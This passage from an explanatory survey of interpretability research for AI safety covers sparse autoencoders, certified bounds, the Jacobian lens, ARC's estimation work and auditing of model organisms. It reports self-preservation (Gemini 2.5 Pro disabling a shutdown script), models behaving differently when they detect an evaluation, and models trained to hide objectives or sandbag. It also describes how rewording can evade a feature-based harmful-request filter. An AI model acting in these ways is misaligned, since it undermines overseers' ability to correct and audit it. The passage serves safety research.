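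When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 features, and one came close to only 3. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest features for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but the fourth found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%.

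When there are many more directions than dimensions, many different combinations of directions can rebuild roughly the same vector, and the training objective does not favour the true combination. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features. This is bad for safety work because the topics an auditor most wants to detect may be rare in the training text.

Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders that could learn very little and tested them on activations from real models (Gemma and Llama). One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another fixed the encoder's, and a third let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted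 changes to the model's answers.

The last pair of numbers is the most surprising because targeted changes are interventions, and an intervention can evidently succeed with features that are close to random. The third version is less random than it sounds, though, because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could therefore end up within 53 degrees of it. The results show that the standard scores are not enough to verify an autoencoder's features, but not that fully trained autoencoders have learned nothing.

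### How rewording changes the features

An auditor who relies on features also needs them to stay the same when someone rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of small open-weight models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. From each sentence they took from a standard text collection, they picked a word that has many dictionary meanings. They then reworded the text before that word to one of three degrees: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the text completely.

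The Jaccard index measured how many of the 20 most active features remained in the top 20. It is the number of features on both top-20 lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 distinct features, so they score 10/30, or 0.33.

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations that all the rewordings produced and took the smallest box that contained them. They then searched the box for the point that disturbed the top 20 most. That point need not match any real sentence. The table gives the average result of this search for each model's worst layer, not a direct comparison of sentences with their rewordings.

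| Model and replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
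| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features survived, and 0.05 means that about two did. The GPT-2 transcoder kept 16 or 17 after one synonym swap and about 11 after a full rephrasing. On both Gemma models, however, the autoencoder did better, so transcoders aren't more stable in general.

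In one example, the request was to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, such as cellular processes and mold growth. Ladner and Althoff searched for a point that suppressed these four features within the box for one-synonym changes. They found one where all four dropped out of the top eight, so a filter that looked for them would have let the request through. A permitted change could be as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but Ladner and Althoff do not report a reworded sentence that suppressed all four features.

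### Certified limits on the error

Stable features don't prove that a replacement network is faithful. One that showed the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect Jaccard index. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the replacement network and the model. Their criterion for an autoencoder is that, for every point h in the box,

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate

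where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the MLP's. The true worst case lies between the largest difference that a search can find and the smallest δ that a verifier can prove. The researchers check one layer at a time and build each box from recorded activations, so the verifier never has to deal with attention. A typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

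At layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that δ was below 1 for the autoencoder in a typical case, which is about as much as rewording changed the model's own activations. The gap widened in later layers, so much that they think it rules out meaningful interpretation. The differences found by search grew as well, so loose bounds do not explain the widening. For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the typical worst case was between 0.055 and 0.225 after one synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 after a full rephrasing.

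Next, they retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a training loss that penalised the size of the verifier's error set. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the features easier to read. Reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. The typical bound after retraining was still about 50, many times the bound at layer 1 without retraining. In a separate test with boxes of fixed sizes, retraining nearly tripled the bound for the smallest box, from 11 to 30, and lowered it for the larger ones.

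The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It calculates the range of each feature's strength over the box, and a feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach the bottom of its range. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test. If s features pass, the Jaccard index must be at least s/(40 − s), which is 0.05 for two features and 0.08 for three.

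GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym. Some of the changes in features may therefore correctly reflect changes in the model. Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability that remained after retraining to the model. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much of the instability comes from the model. A first step would be to repeat the experiment with only the rewordings that leave the prediction unchanged.

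Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement network can still be incomplete. If it has too few features, it may have none for the dangerous thing an auditor wants to find. They hope eventually to link the checks on single layers into a proof about a whole language model, but their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

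Before these studies appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind had begun to doubt sparse autoencoders because the tools did poorly on a practical task. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a classifier built from a few readable features should ignore accidental patterns and so work better on new kinds of data. They tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests to a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get past a model's refusals. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

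A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they worked on similar data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction left out information about harmful intent that the safety filter needed.

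The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the data sets. The team removed these before the comparison, which may have helped the probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also detect such flaws. They found no way of adding autoencoders to ordinary probes that consistently improved on the ordinary methods alone.

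Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. At the end of November it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a task with a measurable result that bears on the safety of advanced AI, and tries the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the earlier work on lowering reconstruction error as a tactical mistake. Nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible.

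In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Their explanation required no access to activations and led to a testable prediction, which many lists of features do not provide.

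A task can also mislead. The post describes a lie detector that catches only written admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real deception. The negative results also don't cover every use of autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that autoencoders are weaker for acting on concepts people already have in mind, and especially strong for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits the evidence well. People can build a probe for harmful intent because they know to look for it, but they cannot label examples of a problem they have not yet imagined.

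### The case for ambitious work

One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, around a practical task. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that the team disagrees about how much of it to do. It argues only that the field currently does too much undirected research. Three results from 2026 give some support for continuing it.

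Arora and colleagues question whether circuit tracing needs replacement networks. They built circuits from each neuron's activation, and these were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, which made neurons look unsuitable because their circuits were much larger than those built from autoencoder features. RelP closed the remaining gap between neuron and feature circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement.

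Because neurons are part of the model, a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a new dictionary each time the model changes. Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer, which is causal evidence about a reasoning step that does not appear in the model's output.

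However, a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Ladner and Althoff point out that a neuron in a circuit may still respond to several unrelated things. Grammar is also much easier to explain than the behaviour that worries safety researchers. The sentences follow fixed patterns, and people know the rule that the circuit should implement, whereas nobody could write down in advance what a circuit for deception should contain.

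Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain activations in ordinary language instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions read as plausible accounts and, by the researchers' measures, became more informative as training went on. Good reconstruction did not guarantee correct parts in the results with artificial features, which is a reason for caution here. The two models could in principle pass information through details of wording that mislead a human reader.

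Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) takes a different route. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words that it tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

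J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The method multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in one sentence. The method doesn't need labeled examples or a network trained to imitate the model.

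When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it counted, but the readout from its middle layers also included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout when the model had detected an evaluation, and removing the corresponding representations could expose hidden malicious behaviour.

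The researchers call the set of activations that a few such word directions can express the J-space. They tested its role by intervening on activations. They could measure how strongly an activation pointed towards each of two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, currency or continent. When the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

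This is stronger evidence than a readable list of words, because it connects the representations to what the model can do. It also goes some way towards a general account of how a model reasons, a kind of result the pragmatic researchers had come to think was far out of reach. But the lens is an approximation that mainly covers single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so a readout that shows nothing harmful cannot rule out a harmful process that works without concepts the model is ready to put into words.

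## Can an explanation be turned into a proof or a calculated estimate?

An explanation of a network can look convincing and still be wrong. Some researchers test explanations by using them to prove bounds on how a network behaves over a whole set of inputs. Others use them to estimate that behaviour without a proof. A poor explanation gives a loose bound or an inaccurate estimate.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

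Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this is feasible only when there are few inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to find much shorter proofs. Each proof has two parts:

1. A program C takes the network's weights and calculates a number, using shortcuts that the explanation suggests.
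2. A written argument shows that, for any weights at all, this number is never higher than the network's true average score.

In symbols, C(weights) ≤ average score over all inputs. The score can be accuracy or anything else that people can define formally.

If the explanation is mistaken, the program can guarantee less, but the bound still holds because the argument covers all possible weights. This is an advantage over the tools of the previous section, where an unfaithful explanation can mislead without warning.

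The program also assumes that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take whatever values would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation replaces those values with zeros or averages.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to run them all and compare every proof with the model's actual accuracy. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

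In these models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the answer. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 39, 10, 40, 3, the head would give roughly 77% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head.

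Since order hardly matters, the program doesn't have to check every arrangement. For a given largest number and last number, it can also assume that the remaining places all hold the worst-case other number. That leaves combinations of at most three different numbers, so there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, to check.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for five of them.

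| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the attention, copying and direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use further shortcuts that avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

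The separate checks need about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and they still guarantee 95.3%. Shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation. Gross and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length. Proof length and the tightness of the bound could therefore be used together to measure how good an explanation is, regardless of whether a person finds it readable.

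Even the 95.3% is weak safety evidence, though, because it allows an error rate of 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate. Testing would give a much lower limit. If testers ran a thousand random sequences and one went wrong, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.5%.

### Small errors that compound

The explanation describes the main mechanism, and what it leaves out looks like noise. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone has explained why it happens.

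Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1 to a score. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will usually be between −2 and 2, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 in the worst case. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network will almost always get it right, but the proof can't guarantee that it will. In a deeper network, later layers can also magnify the errors from earlier ones.

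The direct path in the number-comparing models shows how severe this can be. It contributes almost nothing to the models' answers, but when one proof simplified it and used only a standard matrix decomposition to bound the resulting error, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and regard them as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models. The models in the experiment had only one layer, so errors could not build up much. A chat assistant has dozens of layers, and researchers can explain only a small part of what each one does.

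### Circuits that match the model over a region

Later work proves narrower claims about larger networks. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the usual check of a circuit on sample inputs with proofs for image networks. They define two guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within δ of the whole network's output for every input in a region, such as all images within ε of a photograph.
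- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output at a given input stays within δ of the network's output even if the other parts take any values they could reach on inputs from a region.

To prove input robustness, the researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs.

Their search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. If it repeats this until no single component can be removed, the remaining circuit is locally minimal, but a much smaller one may still exist. Suppose a network adds three signals, two of which always cancel. Removing only one of those two changes the output, so a search that tries single removals keeps all three signals, even though removing both would change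 nothing. Finding the smallest circuit takes more computation.

Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the model after even infinitesimal changes to the input, whereas the new circuits provably matched it throughout the region. Each step of the search needs its own proof, so the experiments cover only standard vision networks from verification research, and the method is still far from finding circuits in a chat assistant.

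### Whether an attention head keeps its role

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues report a method for analyzing how a single attention head in a language model behaves when its input changes slightly. The method checks whether the head still attends most to the same token, whether certain tokens still receive at least a given share of its attention, and how concentrated its attention remains.

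The method keeps track of the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in these ranges:

- first token: 0.5 to 0.7
- second token: 0.3 to 0.5
- third token: 0.2 to 0.4

The lowest values in the ranges already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always receives the most attention. Taken separately, the ranges would also allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

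Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. An earlier analysis had identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which detect when a name is repeated. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 behaved this way in all 60 and head 1 in 36. They then allowed every number in the tokens' internal representations to change by up to 0.0005. They could certify that head 10 kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 1 in only one. When they doubled the permitted change, they could still certify head 10 in 95% of the sentences, but head 1 in none.

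The earlier description was correct for the original sentences, but it did not show that one of the two heads was far more fragile, which matters to anyone using the heads in a monitor. Head 1's failures probably reflect a real difference between the heads rather than loose bounds, because in tests on a smaller model the method's first-layer bounds were very close to the worst cases a search could find.

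The permitted changes are tiny. The researchers estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. None of the four heads they examined passed at 0.002. The certificates therefore don't cover replacing one word with another, which is the kind of change a user or an attacker would make.

The method also becomes slower and weaker as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while a search was unable to break 90.9% of cases. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

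Beyond the first layer, the "certified" results of Zhang and colleagues are not sound bounds, because they depend on an estimate from samples. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a sound bound on one of the errors in their calculation, but in practice they use a tighter figure, which they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is encouraging.

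### A circuit built so that it could be verified

Developers can also change a model until a proof becomes possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small. The July version of the paper describes a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, the same kind of task studied in OpenAI's sparse models.

Somani first replaced the parts of the model that are hard to express as constraints. He swapped the exponentials in attention for a piecewise-linear function, and the usual units in the MLP layers for simpler ones. He then removed all 25 normalisation steps, which increased the model's prediction loss by only 0.0087. The finished model's loss was 3.21, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary model he trained in the same way.

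Next he replaced the attention calculation in the circuit with a short program that uses only the tokens and their positions to select an earlier token. He froze every other part of the model and trained only the connections that carry the program's result to the output. This restriction was necessary because networks can learn to bypass an inserted program. In an earlier experiment with 8,000 parameters, ordinary retraining restored the right answers, but the model no longer needed the program to produce them.

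The final circuit has three edges, or connections between parts. They run from the token representations to the first MLP layer, from there to the program, and from the program to the output. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 prompts that he had fixed in advance:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit chose the same mark as a written reference program on all 1,280 prompts.
- **Invariance:** changes that should not matter to the task never changed its choice.
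- **Edge necessity:** deleting any one of the three edges changed the choice on 640 prompts, exactly half.
- **Robustness:** the choice stayed the same when every number in the final activations changed by up to 0.01.

For the robustness proof, let m be the circuit's score for the right mark minus its score for the wrong one, and let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. Changing each activation by at most ε can reduce m by at most εd, so the circuit still chooses the right mark whenever m > εd. The smallest value of m/d on any prompt was 0.01515, so the proof holds for ε = 0.01 on every prompt. All the checks together took 67 seconds.

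A computer can prove equivalence on a finite list by trying every prompt. A solver adds more to the robustness result, because the activations can change in infinitely many ways. The specification compares only the scores of the two quotation marks, so the circuit would pass even if the model gave some other word a higher score than either.

Somani verified a modified version of the model, in which the circuit runs with its missing connections set to zero. The proofs therefore do not apply to the original model or to other routes through the modified one. To rely on the proofs, developers would have to deploy the circuit itself or show separately that the rest of the model does not override it.

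His attempts to extract an exact circuit without building one show why he took this route. On the closely related task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, small circuits were nearly always right, but they made mistakes on prompts that he had not used to find them. The extracted circuit matched exactly only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the extraction localised very little. A circuit that is nearly always right may be good enough to help a person understand a model, but a proof that covers every prompt fails if there is even one exception.

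### Explanations that no person needs to understand

In all this work, people look for a mechanism simple enough to describe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, drops that requirement. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is written in a formal language and read by an algorithm. It may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible to people.

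The aim is to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose developers have a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. They want to know the probability that it flags the model's output on a random input, and to train the model to reduce that probability. Sampling is impractical for both if catastrophes are extremely rare.

An explanation can help when it reveals structure in the model. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

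ARC believes that explanations of this kind always exist and states the belief as the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network takes two random strings of bits, a context c and an input x, and returns a number. The principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

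1. G runs in time O(T/ε²), where T is the time needed to run the network once.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the average squared error from sampling, which means running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. Both methods use the same amount of computing up to a constant factor, so the principle implies that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling.

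The context c is there to prevent cheating. Without it, π could just contain the right answer, and G could copy it. With many possible contexts, π is too short to list all the answers.

ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but the idea is that G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its output is always 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each of those 100 inputs and 0 for the rest, because it has no structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere.

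ARC expects structure to make up for the lack of sampling. In another example, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs a 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can get the exact figure by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

The principle remains a conjecture. Even if true, it would guarantee only that an explanation exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a stronger version, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training.

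### From one unit to a whole network

A single ReLU unit, max(0, z), shows how a calculation can replace sampling. If z follows a standard normal distribution, with density φ(z), the mean output is

∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Sampling gives the same number much more slowly. The variance of the output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the standard error after N draws is √(0.341/N). Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 341,000 draws, and each further decimal place takes 100 times as many.

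Networks are harder because their units depend on each other. An example is the two-input network from the section on formal verification, y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), with independent standard normal inputs. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 2, so each unit has a mean of √2 × 0.399 ≈ 0.564, and the exact mean of y is 2/√π ≈ 1.128.

Suppose another unit computes max(0, y − 2). Its mean depends on how y varies as well as on the mean of y. Treating y as normally distributed and the first two units as independent gives an estimate of 0.154. Accounting for the fact that only one of those two units can be active at a time changes the estimate to 0.068. The true value is 0.101. The remaining error comes from treating y as normal, although it is never negative and has a long upper tail.

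To correct errors like this, ARC uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry them through a network as follows:

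1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the weighted sums change the cumulants.
3. At each layer of ReLU units, approximate the function by a series of polynomials and use it to estimate the cumulants of the outputs.
4. After the last layer, read off the mean.

The researchers choose K, the highest order of cumulant that they track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs and 17 million triples, so the amount of computation rises quickly with K. In a wide network with random weights, however, each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so the sum is close to normally distributed. This makes the higher cumulants small, so the method can drop most of them.

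This calculation passes a summary of many inputs through the layers, as a verifier does with bounds. But bounds assume that errors combine in the worst possible way, while cumulants describe how they typically combine. The method therefore avoids the compounding errors that ruin compact proofs, but its result is not guaranteed.

### How much it gains over sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a large number n of neurons in every layer, their best method takes about 1/n as long as sampling to reach the same average accuracy. The result holds for random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small error tolerance.

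Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true means. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, in some cases more, with four. With eight layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order became worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the paper, the current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it.

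Rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the last step so that the network returned 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the mean a probability. With the same amount of computing as the mechanistic method, sampling could run about 5,700 inputs. For probabilities below one in 5,700, that sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. The mechanistic method had a typical error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, about one in 570,000. Testers who saw no failures in 5,700 trials could only conclude that the failure rate was below about one in 1,900.

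Posts by the Alignment Research Center describe its earlier work on rare events in trained language models, where the task was to estimate how likely a transformer is to produce one particular token. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling there too. The team then moved to random networks, where it could prove more about its methods.

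The later results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are still about random problems. One set of methods, announced after the work on random networks, estimates averages of products of random quantities. ARC has also started a contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The contest networks have 32 layers, according to jamesrahenry, who writes a newsletter about the contest. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, ARC's current methods break down as depth grows.

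### What is missing for trained networks

Training creates particular combinations of neurons that work together, so the weights are far from random and a few high-order cumulants can become very important. A method that drops all cumulants above a certain order will miss these, and tracking every cumulant would take far too much computation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to solve this by giving the estimator advice about which relationships to track. In the plan described in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an algorithm would monitor training, detect structure as it appears and turn it into advice. The estimator would then use the advice and a description of the inputs to calculate a quantity that matters for safety.

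The closest case so far is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on this case but no complete solution. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used calculated estimates instead of samples to train an eight-neuron-wide network to imitate a random one twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

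Another problem is that the calculation starts from an input distribution with a known formula. Nobody has a formula for what people type into a chat assistant, because developers have only examples. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that people can find such explanations for neural networks with manageable resources at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Researchers cannot yet use these methods to get evidence about today's assistants.

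### What a bound and an estimate justify

The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the catastrophe that requires three conditions assumes that the conditions are independent. If they aren't, as when the same disguise can fool two detectors, the only certain bound is the one for a single condition, one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

A sound bound justifies the claim that a quantity is at most some value. The bound holds for this particular network, even if an adversary designed the network, and a sceptic who rejects the explanation still has to accept the bound. People can therefore compare it directly with a regulator's limit.

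An estimate justifies a weaker claim than a proof does. The theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the squared error only on average over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network may be much too low. Random sampling also has errors, but it comes with a confidence level that holds for any network. A mechanistic estimate has no such error bar unless people have checked the method on many similar networks. They can do this for common events but not for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

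Estimates are still useful where mistakes can be corrected. Developers could use them to choose which of two models to test first, or to find inputs to examine more closely. ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. A model trained this way might learn to avoid dangerous behaviour that never occurred in training, but it might also learn to exploit errors in the estimator, an example of Goodhart's law.

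ARC answers that the explanation should record how training selected the weights, including any lucky or unlucky choices. This may work, but the estimator can't always verify such a record, and ARC does not require it to. So an outside auditor who received only the finished weights and the explanation would have to trust whoever had watched the training.

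## Which methods find hidden faults when they are compared directly?

Researchers can measure how well a method finds faults only if they already know what the faults are. They don't know this for an ordinary model, so they train a fault into a model and see whether auditors can find it. They call the altered model a model organism.

### How an auditing experiment works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models. The procedure is much the same in most experiments of this kind:

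1. Researchers choose a fault, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and train a model until it shows the fault reliably.
2. They often train it further to deny the fault, because a model that confesses when asked is no test of an auditor.
3. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, investigate the model with a fixed budget. Some can only send it messages, while others can also read its activations or its training data.
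4. The auditors state what they think the fault is, and the researchers check the answer.

To find out what a tool contributes, researchers have to compare auditors who differ only in whether they have that tool.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment with four teams of people. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, networks that imitate human ratings and score a language model's replies during training. The language model learned to pursue this objective, and then to conceal that it was doing so.

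Three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspecting sparse autoencoder features was one of several techniques in the game. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as evidence for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than "the team denied data access".

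The result does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the weaker team lacked the training data as well as the interpretability tools. Searching that data for the examples that taught the model its objective can be enough to reveal it. The game shows that people with broad access can uncover a model's hidden objective, but it does not show how much of their success came from reading activations.

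Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as a user.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe another game from 2025, in which the hidden fault was deliberate underperformance on tests. Auditors with only black-box access could not tell which models had it. Games with human teams are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again.

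### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers could run each audit 16 times. They planted each of 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate the fault or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to discourage confessions. One trained the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the fault, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 faults with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions gives 56 models.

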